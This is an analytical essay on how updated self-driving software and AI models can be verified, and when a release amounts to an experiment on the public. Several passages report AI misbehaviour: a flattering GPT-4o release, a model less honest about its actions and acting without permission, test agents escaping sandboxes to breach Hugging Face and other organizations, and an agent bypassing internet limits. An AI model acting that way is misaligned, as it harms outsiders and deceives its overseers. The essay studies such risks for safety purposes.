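Waymo can say with some confidence that every car had the new software on a given date. Tesla could say that every car had received an update, but not that the corrected behaviour was switched on in all of them, because part of the Autopilot remedy was optional and reversible.

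Investigations of Tesla's newer products concern faults that may not have a fix yet. BGR's *Waymo Issued A Huge Safety Recall On Its Self-Driving Cars* mentions that 58 reports prompted an investigation into Tesla's self-driving software. NHTSA also opened an investigation into Tesla's Cybercab one day after the car launched in Austin, according to the Los Angeles Times.

### GPT-4o and GPT-6.1 Astra

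In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew a version of GPT-4o that flattered users and returned to an earlier one. A rollback is the safest way to undo a regression, because the company already knows how the earlier version behaves and can remove the fault without understanding it.

The rollback removed only the flattery that the April update had added. If the fault was that version's unusual eagerness to please, the rollback fully fixed it. If the fault was the model's broader tendency to tell people what they want to hear, the rollback restored whatever flattery the earlier version had, and any repair had to come from the new training methods that OpenAI promised. Outsiders have little evidence for judging that promise. They have no equivalent of a school district's video footage, regulators cannot open a recall query into a chatbot, and once a company has withdrawn a version, other people can no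 longer compare it with its replacement.

Waymo might also have considered a rollback in October 2025, since its fault had appeared with a particular release. It wrote a correction instead, and finished installing it 18 days after deciding to deploy it. A rollback would have removed any other improvements in the August software. It also would not have fully fixed the fault, because Atlanta had reported passes since May, before that release.

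The Wall Street Journal reported in September 2026 that OpenAI had shelved the planned launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after internal safety tests. Because the model was not deployed, the case provides no evidence on whether updates work. It does bear on the assumption that companies can discover faults only by releasing a system, since some faults show up in internal tests and a company can then keep them from reaching users.

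### Fixes that may have held

The public record makes updates look worse than they are, because failures are much easier to find than successes. A remedy that works leads to no further citations, recall query or news story. To estimate how often software recalls succeed, someone would have to check every such recall over some period, including those that drew little attention, for recurrences over a known amount of driving. Waymo's recalls for school buses, floods and construction zones were all followed by further problems, but three recalls by one company are too few to estimate a success rate for others.

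Even among these cases, some updates plausibly succeeded. The last citation that Waymo attributed to its August software dates from 14 November 2025, three days before it finished installing the correction. By the company's own analysis, that specific fault ended when the correction arrived, although its cars continued to pass buses for other reasons.

The broader fault may also be gone. Between March and November 2026 there were about 20 weeks of term, and at the rate Austin recorded in the winter, its cameras alone should have caught about 20 violations. Waymo says there were no citations in Austin or anywhere else. If that is accurate, and if the company kept driving at the hours when school buses run, chance does not plausibly explain the absence of citations. Later changes, rather than the update that Waymo had described as sufficient, would then have removed the fault. The faulty release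 went into wide use in mid-September 2025, so exposure to the fault would have lasted about six months instead of two.

Waymo could plausibly have solved school buses before construction zones. A school bus looks much the same in every American city, it signals in a standard way, and the rule for drivers is short. Road crews set out cones, signs and barriers differently at each site and move them during the night. In Chang and colleagues' terms, the failures at school buses may fall into a few groups that engineers can find and correct, while construction zones may produce many rare ones. In that case, the June software could have fixed the failures at every layout Waymo had seen by the spring, and a car running it could still have met a new layout near Burlingame in November.

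## What can be verified before release and after each update

Before Waymo returned its cars to freeways in June 2026, its engineers had to judge whether the new software could handle construction zones. Engineers divide this kind of judgement into verification and validation. Verification means checking that a system meets its specification, the statement of what it is supposed to do. Validation means checking that a system meeting that specification would do what people need in the conditions where they use it.

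The Boeing 737 MAX had both a verification fault and a validation fault. Checking the display software against Boeing's intentions could have caught the missing disagreement message. But MCAS behaved as designed, so comparing it with the design would have revealed no fault. The design relied on pilots reacting faster than some crews could, and checking that assumption is part of validation.

Learned systems are harder to verify, both before release and after each update. A rule about staying stopped for a school bus is exact enough to verify, but there is no such rule for recognizing the bus. Engineers instead use labelled images as examples, which don't specify how the system should label the images that fall between them.

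Validation is harder because the conditions of use vary so much. In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report from the research organization RAND, Kalra and Paddock compare automated cars with curtain air bags. Engineers can define the conditions an air bag will meet and recreate them in a laboratory. They can't do this for everything a car may meet on public roads, so Kalra and Paddock consider extensive road testing essential. A chatbot's conditions of use are even less well defined, since people bring it almost any problem.

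### How far a car must drive to show that it is safe

Test driving does not require an exact specification, because the tester only has to count accidents. But deaths are hard to measure this way because they are rare, even with human drivers.

Suppose a car causes deaths at random, at a rate of r per mile. The chance that it drives n miles without a death is (1 − r)ⁿ, which for small r is very nearly e^(−rn). A tester wants a distance so long that a car with a death rate of r or worse would probably not complete it cleanly. If the tester accepts a chance of 1 − C of being misled, where C is the confidence level, then e^(−rn) = 1 − C, and therefore

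n = −ln(1 − C) / r.

To show with 95 per cent confidence that its death rate is no higher than the average for human drivers, a self-driving fleet has to cover about three times the average distance between deaths (−ln(0.05) ≈ 3) without a death. American roads had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013, so the fleet would have to drive about 275 million miles. Kalra and Paddock calculate that 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need 12.5 years. Waymo's fleet would need a little over two and a half years at the two million miles a week it was covering in the autumn of 2025. A single death during the test would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles.

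The result means that a car no safer than human drivers would pass such a test at most one time in 20, not that a car that passes is 95 per cent likely to be safe. Even a car that caused half as many deaths per mile as human drivers would complete the 275 million miles without a death only 22 per cent of the time.

Kalra and Paddock therefore also ask how far cars would have to drive to show that they are 20 per cent safer than human drivers, if the test allows for some failures and has an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real improvement of that size. The times in brackets are for a fleet driving two million miles a week:

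| What the test has to show, at 95 per cent confidence | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A rate no higher than human drivers', with no failure seen | 275 million miles (2.6 years) | 3.9 million miles (2 weeks) | 1.6 million miles (6 days) |
| A rate 20 per cent lower than human drivers' | 11 billion miles (over a century) | 161 million miles (18 months) | 65 million miles (7 months) |

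### Counting lesser events

Given the table, counting crashes is an obvious shortcut. Bishop (2016) recommended it in *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take*, a post to a mailing list for safety engineers. He pointed out that seat belts and air bags keep most crashes from becoming fatal, and that driverless cars will still have them. He read from RAND's graph that about a million miles would be enough, which 100 cars could drive in a year at 10,000 miles each. Martyn Thomas (2016) replied that this holds only if the cars meet the same range of conditions as the human drivers, with the same frequency.

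Comparing crash counts with those of human drivers also assumes that the crashes are equally likely to be serious. An automated car might avoid nearly all minor collisions in city traffic but drive at full speed into an object it failed to recognize. It would then have a low crash rate, but a worrying share of its crashes would be severe. Some dangerous behaviour hardly appears in crash figures. Waymo's cars passed stopped school buses dozens of times, and the company reported no collisions. Counting such violations, or near misses, gives engineers many more data points. But they then have to estimate how often a near miss becomes an injury, and they may only have data from human drivers to base that estimate on.

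The figures for human drivers are uncertain. Kalra and Paddock cite an estimate that 25 per cent of injuries and 60 per cent of crashes go unreported, so a company that records every minor crash may look worse than it should. The human benchmark also changes over time. The American death rate fell from 1.73 per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013, partly because cars protected their occupants better.

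### What simulation adds

In a simulator, engineers can stage a rare situation as often as they like without endangering anyone. The risk of driving is roughly

risk per mile = f₁p₁ + f₂p₂ + ... + the risk from situations nobody listed,

where each f is how often a situation arises per mile and each p is the chance that the car then fails. Simulation is good at estimating p. Suppose a situation arises once in a million miles. By the formula above, 3,000 clean runs would show with 95 per cent confidence that the car fails in it less than one time in 1,000. On the road, the fleet would have to drive about 3 billion miles to meet the situation that often.

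The 3,000 runs must vary as real encounters do, or they amount to a few runs repeated many times. The simulated camera images have to resemble real ones, and the simulated pedestrians have to react as real people would. Waymo's tests with real school buses in an Austin car park did not stop the later violations, and a simulator is usually less like real traffic than those tests were. Simulation can't estimate f, which has to be estimated from driving on real roads. It also doesn't help with the last term in the formula, because nobody can simulate a situation they haven't thought of.

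### Evidence about one version

All these calculations assume that the software stays the same throughout the test. If a company updated its cars every two months, a 275-million-mile test at Waymo's 2025 pace would span about 16 versions, each driving only a small part of the distance.

A newer version can easily be worse. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 and had its successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, ready for testing within the month. *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, by thezvi, quotes a Wall Street Journal interview in which Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the new model was less honest with users about which actions it had taken and more inclined to push ahead without permission. OpenAI learned this by testing GPT-6.1 Astra, and could not have learned it from experience with GPT-6 Astra, however good.

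The cautious course is to treat every updated system as new and start counting again from zero. This approach assumes only that the test resembles real use. A fleet of Waymo's size could retest an update for injuries in a couple of weeks if none occurred, but it could not do the same for deaths. Frequent retesting also makes a lucky pass more likely. If a company tested ten versions, each exactly as dangerous as human drivers, there would be a 40 per cent chance that at least one passed.

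A company can instead argue that the new version is so similar to the old one that most of the old evidence still applies. Let d be the share of miles on which the two versions behave differently, and q the chance per mile that the new one fails on those miles. Then

new failure rate ≤ old failure rate + d × q.

Suppose the versions differ on one mile in 1,000, and the company wants to show that the update adds at most one death per 100 million miles. It has to show that q is below one in 100,000, which takes about 300,000 miles without a death where the versions differ. Cars would have to drive 300 million ordinary miles to cover that many, so the argument reduces the mileage needed only if engineers can identify those miles and concentrate the testing on them.

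In conventional code, developers can often determine what an update could affect by tracing which functions the change reaches. Retraining may alter nearly every weight in a model, and then developers can find where the two versions differ only by comparing their behaviour. Interactions between components also cause problems, as they did in Waymo's school-bus fault.

In *The Alignment Flywheel*, Malomgré and Simoens (2026) propose an architecture that would make similarity easier to argue. One component proposes an action, a separate "Safety Oracle" scores it, and an enforcement layer allows it, blocks it or refers it to a person. When a new failure is found, engineers patch the oracle without changing the proposing component. Each patch comes with regression tests, and engineers release it in stages and can roll it back. Most such patches would be restrictions. If the oracle is a learned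 model, a patch may also disrupt its other judgements. Malomgré and Simoens have demonstrated the design in two scenarios and acknowledge that they lack empirical evidence for all its intended uses.

Regression tests rerun old cases on the new version, so they catch what an update breaks only if someone has already written a test for it. They also lose value if developers keep adjusting the system until it passes the same tests.

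Another option, often called shadow mode, is to run the new version alongside the old one without letting it act. In a car, the new software receives the live camera images and computes what it would do while the old software drives. This is a safe way to find situations in which the two would act differently. But the recording doesn't show what would have happened next if the new version had been in control. If the new version would have braked and the old one didn't, nobody knows whether the car behind would have stopped in time. The same problem arises with a chatbot, because the user responds to the old version's reply. Testers could therefore miss a tendency to flatter that builds up over a long conversation.

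A staged release shows how an update performs in use, because a few cars or users get it before everyone else. It assumes that serious faults will appear early and in small numbers. If 5 per cent of a fleet driving two million miles a week ran an update for two weeks, those cars would cover 200,000 miles. If none of them crashed, that would show, at 95 per cent confidence, only that the crash rate is below 1,500 per 100 million miles, about eight times the reported rate for human drivers. Staging catches large regressions and limits how many people they reach, but the first people to get the new version bear the risk for everyone else.

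### Formal proof

A test checks one input at a time. A formal proof covers every input within a stated range.

A small network has two inputs, x and y, each between 0 and 1. One unit computes max(0, x − y), another computes max(0, y − x), and the output is their sum. An engineer wants to prove that the output never exceeds 1.5. A quick method finds the range of each unit separately. Each lies between 0 and 1, so this method can show only that the sum is at most 2, which is not enough. An exact method splits the problem into cases. If x is at least y, the second unit gives 0 and the output is x − y, which is at most 1. If y is larger, the first unit gives 0 and the output is y − x, which is also at most 1, so the proof succeeds.

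The drawback of the exact method is that each such unit can double the number of cases to check. In 2017 Katz and colleagues presented Reluplex, a tool that proved properties of networks for an experimental collision-avoidance system for drones. Each network had 300 of these units and so up to 2³⁰⁰ cases, a number with 91 digits. The tool succeeded by ruling out whole groups of cases at once.

Later tools have verified claims about image classifiers with more than 100 million weights, but only narrow claims, typically that a very small change to one particular photograph won't change the classifier's answer. This falls far short of proving that the classifier recognizes school buses, a claim nobody could state exactly. Large chatbots are bigger still, and there appears to be no published proof that one will never, for instance, obey instructions hidden in an email.

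A proof holds only for the exact weights it covers, but a computer can repeat it after every update, so it is well suited to systems that change often. A proof that assumes exact arithmetic may not hold for a deployed system whose hardware rounds.

For now, proofs are most useful for the conventional code around a network. Engineers could prove that a car never moves while its perception software reports an extended stop arm, but they would still have to test whether the software detects the arm when it is extended. In the Austin incident of 12 January, the uncertainty was in the car's perception.

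### Safety cases

Neither tests nor proofs are enough alone, so engineers in dangerous industries combine them in a safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. The company states a claim, breaks it into smaller claims, and gives evidence for each.

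For Waymo's school-bus update, the main claim might have been that the cars stay stopped until a bus has finished loading. This would be true only if the car recognizes the bus in any light, puts stopping above everything else, and is not told to pass by a remote agent's mistake. A reviewer would have asked for evidence on the last point, which tests of the driving software alone could not have supplied.

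UL 4600, a standard for autonomous products that UL first published in 2020, is based on the safety case. Philip Koopman was its principal author. The standard lists the hazards and questions that a safety case has to address, but sets no minimum mileage or pass mark. It also calls for independent assessment, and for the company to revise the case when the product changes or experience contradicts it. The standard is voluntary, so a company can ignore it or follow it without publishing the result.

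Safety cases can also be badly wrong, because the people who write them usually want to conclude that the system is safe. In 2006 a British Nimrod military aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and 14 people died. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review found in 2009 that the aircraft's safety case was full of errors, and that the people who prepared it had assumed from the start that the aircraft was safe because it had flown for decades. An AI company that has already announced a launch date is under similar pressure to find its system safe.

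AI researchers took up safety cases fairly recently. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) argues that developers of the most capable models should be able to explain why they think their systems are safe enough, and presents safety cases as one way to do this.

OpenAI published guidelines of this kind on 29 September 2026, after its agents had broken into the AI company Hugging Face in July. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, they cover only reinforcement learning, the training stage in which a model earns rewards for completing tasks, and leave out deployment. OpenAI recommends reviewing training data so that it does not reward cheating, having teams attack the closed environments in which models train, and keeping records of the agents' actions that nobody can alter. It also recommends a live monitor that pauses a run before it does harm.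 thezvi adds that the research lead, the head of safety and the chief scientist must approve a run, and that the process allows for dissent.

OpenAI described full safety cases as "an aspirational north star" and conceded that they are hard to make as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power. thezvi thinks the list would be a great improvement but doubts that it would be a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system. He worries, among other things, that enumerating risks leaves out those nobody has listed. He would also count any attempt by a model to misbehave as an incident, even if a safeguard stopped it.

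By 18 November, OpenAI said it had introduced safety cases. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says a model must now pass a safety review before it moves from research to use by employees, and again before public release. This requirement goes further than the September guidelines, though most of the reviewers are OpenAI's own.

thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* reports that four outside organizations have also begun assessments meant to complement the safety cases. One of them, Apollo Research, will have six people inside OpenAI for four months to examine claims such as "models have not attempted subversion during internal use", the sort of specific claim a safety case needs. OpenAI may ask for confidential evidence to be left out of their reports, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. thezvi considers the access narrower than the employee-level access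 that OpenAI's chief executive had promised. The models that Apollo examines at the start may also be out of date before it reports, because OpenAI had a successor to GPT-6 Astra ready within a month.

### Rules on release and on later changes

On 24 June 2026 a United Nations forum adopted the first global rules for automated driving systems, which do not cover driver assistance. Manufacturers must have their safety management audited, show that the system poses no unreasonable risk, and monitor its performance after release. WAM's *New global rules clear road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reports that the system must drive at least as well as a competent human and comply with traffic rules, and that the evidence must come from simulation, track tests and trials on real roads.

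According to Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's account of the January draft, the rules rely on a safety case and do not prescribe a single performance figure. Manufacturers therefore do not have to drive 275 million miles first. An amendment proposed in June, listed in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), would require manufacturers to document the scope and limitations of each simulation tool, because regulators want to know how far they can trust the simulations.

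The forum adopted the same text under two treaties. Under the 1958 agreement it becomes UN Regulation No. 185, and a vehicle approved in one participating country can be sold in the others without further checks. The United States, Canada and China belong only to the 1998 agreement, which has no mutual recognition, and each country must put the rules into its own law before they bind anyone. WAM expected the rules to take effect within about a month, while a UN official quoted in The Korea Herald's *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* gave January 2027. The later date is more plausible for Regulation No. 185, because regulations under the 1958 agreement normally take effect at least six months after the UN notifies the member countries. Manufacturers were therefore still preparing in late 2026 for rules that did not yet apply.

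In *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026), the FIA, the international federation of motoring clubs, welcomed the rules but called them a beginning, not a definitive validation of the technology.

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act, which became law in May 2024, requires the government to set safety principles under which authorized vehicles are at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. This is a higher standard than the safety record of the average driver, which includes drunk and distracted driving. The company behind an authorized vehicle remains responsible for ensuring that it meets the standard, including after every update. The Act needs detailed regulations before it can fully operate. In 2025, the government planned to allow pilot services from spring 2026 and introduce the full scheme in the second half of 2027, so most of the scheme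 was not yet in place in late 2026.

UN Regulation No. 156 covers vehicle software updates and has been in force since January 2021. The EU has applied it to all new cars since July 2024, but it does not apply to cars sold in the United States. A manufacturer must have an audited system for managing updates, keep track of which software version each vehicle runs, and determine whether an update affects anything that regulators approved. If it does, the manufacturer must go back to the approval authority. A vehicle must also remain safe if an installation fails. A manufacturer can meet all these requirements and still release an update that doesn't repair the fault.

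American medical regulators can instead approve some changes in advance. Since December 2022, the law has allowed the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to approve a predetermined change control plan together with a device, and in December 2024 the agency issued final guidance on these plans for devices that use AI. The plan describes the changes the manufacturer intends to make, how it will develop and test them, and what harm they might do. The manufacturer can then make those changes without a new application each time. For example, the maker of software that finds tumours in scans might plan to retrain it on images from new scanners, and to release the new version only if it misses no more tumours than before on a fixed set of test images. A change outside the plan, such as detecting a different disease, may need a new application.

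Of these rules, this scheme, which was in operation in late 2026, comes closest to solving the problem of learned systems that change often. It requires the manufacturer to define in advance what counts as an acceptable update. This works well if the manufacturer can foresee the changes and measure their effects, as with software that detects tumours in scans. A plan for a general chatbot would have to cover much more, and no fixed set of tests could represent everything its users do.

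### Whether demanding evidence amounts to a ban

Some developers and engineers object that nobody can fully verify a learned system, so requiring full verification would in effect ban the technology. They are partly right, because companies can't show before release that a self-driving car causes fewer deaths than human drivers. Only fleets already on the road are large enough to provide that evidence. Kalra and Paddock accept this and think some uncertainty will remain even with better methods.

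But the objection applies only to rules that require certainty, and none of the rules described above does. The UN rules require evidence that the risk is not unreasonable, and the FDA lets manufacturers change approved devices under an agreed plan. The FAA let the revised 737 MAX fly again after 20 months of analysis and tests that engineers could carry out, without proof that it would never crash. Much of the evidence missing from the cases in the previous section, such as the rate at which Waymo's cars pass stopped school buses, could also have been gathered.

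Kalra and Paddock propose pilot studies, followed by scheduled reviews at which regulators adjust the requirements based on what they have learned. Suppose a regulator capped a pilot at 4 million miles. A car ten times as dangerous as human drivers would be expected to injure about 30 people over that distance, so the regulator would notice long before the end. The expected number of deaths would be about 0.4, compared with 0.04 for human drivers. A fleet of the same cars driving 100 million miles would be expected to kill about 11 people. A cap therefore lets companies collect evidence they can't get any other way while limiting the harm if the car turns out to be dangerous, though people who happen to be on those roads still bear some risk.

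For some products, a demand for reasonable evidence would still amount to a ban. One example is an agent that reads strangers' messages, holds its user's passwords and can send money, because a clean record in ordinary use is weak evidence that it would withstand deliberate attacks. A developer who cannot show that the risk is tolerable could release the agent with fewer powers and argue for the others once there is supporting evidence.

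## When a release is an experiment on the public

A capped pilot of the kind Kalra and Paddock propose looks like an experiment on road users, and medicine has strict rules for experiments on people. Researchers must normally obtain each volunteer's informed consent, an independent committee must approve the plan, and someone must be ready to stop the trial. A company that releases a new car or chatbot faces few such requirements. John Danaher raises this difference on his blog, Philosophical Disquisitions (2016). When the iPhone appeared, the effects of nearly everyone using a smartphone were uncertain, yet nobody asked Apple for the decade of trials that a new cancer drug would have needed.

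Whether the medical rules should carry over depends partly on what an experiment is, and the main accounts disagree.

### Four definitions

The philosopher Mike Martin and the engineer Roland Schinzinger described engineering as social experimentation in their textbook *Ethics in Engineering*, first published in 1983. On their account, nearly every engineering project is an experiment, because engineers don't know exactly how a product will behave or how people will use it, and they learn a good deal by monitoring it after sale. They also noted limits to the comparison. An engineering project usually has no control group, its makers mainly want a working product, and the people exposed to it have rarely given informed consent. Martin and Schinzinger thought that engineers should seek that consent, if necessary from a group that represents the people affected.

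Krohn and Weyer (1994), in *Society as a laboratory*, set a narrower test, under which an experiment needs hypotheses about what will happen, a situation in which someone can vary the conditions and observe the effects, and an organized research process with links to scientific institutions. Different people can do different parts of this. A power company may run a reactor while scientists elsewhere work out how it could fail. In 1975, for example, a candle started a serious fire at the Browns Ferry nuclear plant. A major safety study the year before had not considered that burning cable insulation could start a major accident, and later simulation tests found deficiencies in almost all American reactors. Theories of reactor safety predict accidents, so the accidents that engineers try hardest to prevent also test those theories.

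Krohn and Weyer prefer to speak of hazardous change rather than an experiment when there is no organized research, but they don't always do so. When Dow, which made herbicides contaminated with dioxin, was accused of having done no research on long-term exposure, Krohn and Weyer answered that the exposure was the research. That is true only to the extent that somebody was collecting the results.

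In *An Ethical Framework for Evaluating Experimental Technology*, the philosopher Ibo van de Poel (2015) calls a technology experimental if people have too little experience of operating it to readily judge its social benefits and risks. His definition does not mention researchers. Google Glass, a computer worn as spectacles, was experimental in this sense, but a new bridge of a known design is not. A technology can also be experimental in only one respect. After more than fifty years, people know a lot about running nuclear power stations but very little about storing the waste for 10,000 years.

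Under the rules on research with human subjects, whether an activity counts as research depends on its purpose. The Common Rule, the main US regulation, defines research as a systematic investigation designed to develop or contribute to generalizable knowledge. The Belmont Report, which a US national commission wrote in the late 1970s, says that using an untested treatment is not research merely because the treatment is new. A doctor who tries it only to help the patient is practising medicine. But the commission wanted researchers to study radically new treatments formally at an early stage.

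Van de Poel defines an experiment by what people are exposed to, whereas the Common Rule defines research by the purpose of exposing them. A release can be dangerous and poorly understood even if nobody is studying it, and a careful study can carry almost no risk.

### The death of Elaine Herzberg

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a car that Uber was testing struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, aged 49, as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona (KPBS, 2019). The official account is the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The car was a Volvo fitted with Uber's own automated driving system, and one Uber employee sat at the wheel to supervise. Uber's test cars had driven the route about 50,000 times before.

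The car's radar detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, when she was about 350 feet away. The software first classified her as a vehicle, then as an unknown object, and then alternated between the two before classifying her as a bicycle. Each time the classification changed, the software discarded the record of her earlier positions and treated her as a new object. It therefore kept predicting that she would stay where she was or travel along the next lane. The software could recognize pedestrians, but Uber had not designed it to account for people crossing away from a crosswalk.

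The software determined that a collision was imminent 1.2 seconds before impact, then suppressed braking for one second. Uber had built in this delay because false alarms might make the car brake or swerve violently. In a real emergency the operator was supposed to act, but the car did not alert her when the delay began. When the delay ended, the hardest braking Uber allowed could no longer prevent the crash, and the design did not permit hard braking just to reduce the force of impact. The car sounded an alert, began to slow gently, and hit Herzberg at 39 mph.

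Volvo had built collision warning and emergency braking into the car, but Uber switched them off during tests to avoid possible radar interference. When a British research centre later restaged the crash on a closed course, a standard car of the same model either avoided a dummy pushing a bicycle or slowed significantly before hitting it.

That left the operator as the only safeguard, and her phone was streaming a television show. She spent nearly a third of the trip looking down and looked up about a second before the impact. The NTSB calculated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and start responding in time to prevent the crash. Uber filmed its operators, but supervisors rarely checked the recordings. About five months before the crash, Uber had cut the crew from two operators to one.

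The NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor the road and the system as the probable cause. The contributing factors it listed included Uber's inadequate risk assessment, ineffective oversight of operators and failure to address their complacency, all of which it traced to a poor safety culture. It also listed Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing and Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs.

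The NTSB does not assign legal blame, but its findings make it odd to list the operator first among the causes. It cites research consistently showing that people are very poor at monitoring automation, and get worse when the automation seldom fails. A company that relies on one person's unbroken attention should expect it to lapse. Uber had removed or weakened most of the other protections.

After one of its test cars killed Elaine Herzberg, Uber kept Volvo's emergency braking on during tests, changed its software to track an object's earlier positions and to account for pedestrians crossing anywhere, and put a second operator back in the car. It could have learned the need for most of these changes on a closed track or from its own recordings.

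### Conditions for an acceptable experiment

Calling the Tempe drive an experiment is useful only if experiments have to meet particular standards. Van de Poel derived a set of them from medical ethics. He went through the Nuremberg Code, the Declaration of Helsinki and the Common Rule's criteria for approving research, sorted their articles under four general principles, and adapted the results to technology, where it may be hard to identify the people at risk or to know what the risks are. He arrived at sixteen conditions:

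| Principle | Conditions |
|---|---|
| Avoiding harm | (1) There is no other reasonable way to learn about the risks and benefits. (2) Someone monitors the risks while protecting privacy. (3) The experimenters can and will change or stop the experiment. (4) They contain risks as far as is reasonable, (5) scale up deliberately, (6) stay flexible and avoid lock-in, and (7) do not undermine resilience. |
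| Doing good | (8) It is reasonable to expect social benefits. (9) Responsibilities are clear. |
| Respecting autonomy | (10) Subjects are informed. (11) Democratically legitimate bodies approve. (12) Subjects can influence the experiment and (13) withdraw from it. |
| Justice | (14) Vulnerable people are left out, given extra protection or given particular benefits. (15) Hazards and benefits are fairly shared. (16) Harm is reversible or, failing that, compensated. |

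Van de Poel's conditions leave out two medical requirements. He doesn't ask for a favourable balance of benefit over risk, because nobody knows the benefits and risks of an experimental technology well enough to calculate one. He also replaces each person's consent with collective approval, partly because individual consent would give everyone affected a veto. The conditions are obligations that stronger moral reasons can override, and he does not intend them as a checklist.

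Even so, the conditions show quite precisely what was wrong in Tempe. Uber could have tested its software against a dummy crossing a closed road, so it had another way to learn (condition 1). It recorded its operators without watching the recordings (2), and it removed protections that would have contained the risk (4). It had no safety department, and its head of operations doubled as safety manager without experience in safety (9). People crossing the road could withdraw from the experiment only by staying away (13).

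Whether Uber had democratic approval (11) is debatable. Arizona's elected governor had permitted such tests by executive order, but the state did not require developers to apply, so no official reviewed Uber's plan. The experiment could be stopped (3), since the governor ordered the state to suspend Uber's tests, but he did so eight days after the crash that killed Herzberg.

Most of these failures were in how Uber ran the test. With two alert operators and working emergency brakes, the test would still have been an experiment on the public, but a far more defensible one.

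### From prototypes to paid services

Uber's test is the easiest case to classify. The definitions diverge more as a product gets closer to ordinary use:

| Kind of release | Is experience limited? (van de Poel) | Is there organized research? (Krohn and Weyer) | Is general knowledge the aim? (Common Rule) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prototype with a trained safety driver | Yes | Yes | Usually not |
| Beta software that customers supervise | Yes | If the company studies the drives | Usually not |
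| Paid robotaxi service | For rare harms and new versions | Partly | Usually not |
| Chatbot released to learn how people use it | Yes, at first | Yes | Sometimes |
| Laboratory test that reaches outsiders | Yes | Yes, but not into the outsiders | Sometimes |

Uber's Tempe drive was an experiment in almost any ordinary sense, but it was probably not research on human subjects, because Uber was studying its car to improve its product, not studying the people in the road. The Common Rule would also rarely apply to a private company's tests, since it mainly covers research that the US government conducts or supports. The definition of human subjects research cannot be the only guide to who needs protection, because it probably leaves out cases like this one.

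Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised) gives the operator's task to customers. They have not had Uber's training, no employer can dismiss them for watching television, and they have paid for the software. If professionals become complacent, customers probably will too. *Experiments on Socio-Technical Systems* (2016) points out that a laboratory experimenter controls the system from outside, whereas it is doubtful that anyone stands outside a new technology in society. A Tesla driver is one of the people at risk and also one of the safeguards. Whether Krohn and Weyer would call this an experiment depends on how far Tesla studies the drives. Van de Poel's definition applies either way, even if a company drops the word "beta".

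Waymo sells rides to the public and has enough experience to estimate how often its cars have ordinary collisions. It has much less evidence about deaths, especially for the newest version of its software. Like nuclear power, the service is therefore well understood in some respects and experimental in others. When Waymo returned to freeways in June 2026 with new software for construction zones, its freeway service was experimental again, even though passengers were paying for it. If a company keeps updating its cars, its service may always be experimental with respect to the rarest harms.

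Wider use can make a familiar product experimental too. Oxford University Press' *Autonomous Cars as Social Experiment?*, a teaching case, cites an expert who asks whether automated cars that are safe in small numbers would still be safe if they made up most of the traffic. Human drivers might also learn to take advantage of cars that always give way. This partly answers Danaher's question about smartphones, since a trial with a few hundred volunteers could not have shown what happens when nearly everyone has one.

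Releasing a chatbot may come closest to a classical experiment, since learning from public use is part of OpenAI's policy of iterative deployment. OpenAI also gave the GPT-4o update that it later withdrew to a small number of users before the full release, and compared their reactions with those of other users. Martin and Schinzinger thought engineering projects usually lack this kind of controlled comparison. Although these users had chosen to use a chatbot, they had not chosen to take part in the comparison.

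If OpenAI had meant to publish general findings on how people respond to flattery, the comparison would have met the Common Rule's definition of research. If it only meant to choose the better version, the comparison would have been product development. The risk to users would have been the same either way. The distinction makes more sense in medicine, because a doctor who only wants to help a patient has less reason to take chances than a researcher who wants an answer. A company may want users to keep coming back, which is not always good for them, so its lack of a research aim is much less reassuring.

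### Tests that reached outsiders

According to Krohn and Weyer, scientists may fail in a laboratory without answering to society for it, provided their experiments have practically no effect outside. Experiments meet this condition when the scientists can reverse or interrupt them, or when the effects are negligible. In 2026, some tests of AI agents did not meet it.

Between 11 and 13 July, OpenAI agents being tested for hacking ability broke into Hugging Face's real systems. METR (2026), an organization that evaluates AI models, reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 700 of some 1,200 supposedly isolated agents took part. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. OpenAI found only on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026).

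On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had breached three real organizations during evaluations it had set up incorrectly. The earliest breach was in April, so the company took months to disclose it. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) reports that harmful software from one of the models also ran on 15 systems.

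The evaluations were organized research, but they were not meant to study the organizations that the agents entered, such as Hugging Face. METR thought that the agents were mainly trying to find out how the test was scored. OpenAI had not released the agents to the public, whereas Uber deliberately put its car on a public road. The incidents resemble a leak from a chemical plant more than a drug trial without consent, so the conditions that matter most here are containing the risk, monitoring for an escape and making good the harm. Asking for consent would hardly have helped, because OpenAI did not expect its test to affect anyone outside.

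That excuse becomes weaker each time a test escapes. After several escapes, a developer that runs another test has to treat escape as a foreseeable result, and is choosing to put outsiders at risk. On 20 September an OpenAI agent in a training run again got past restrictions on its internet access, according to Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). OpenAI stopped that run and said it would pause other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models.

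### If every new product is an experiment

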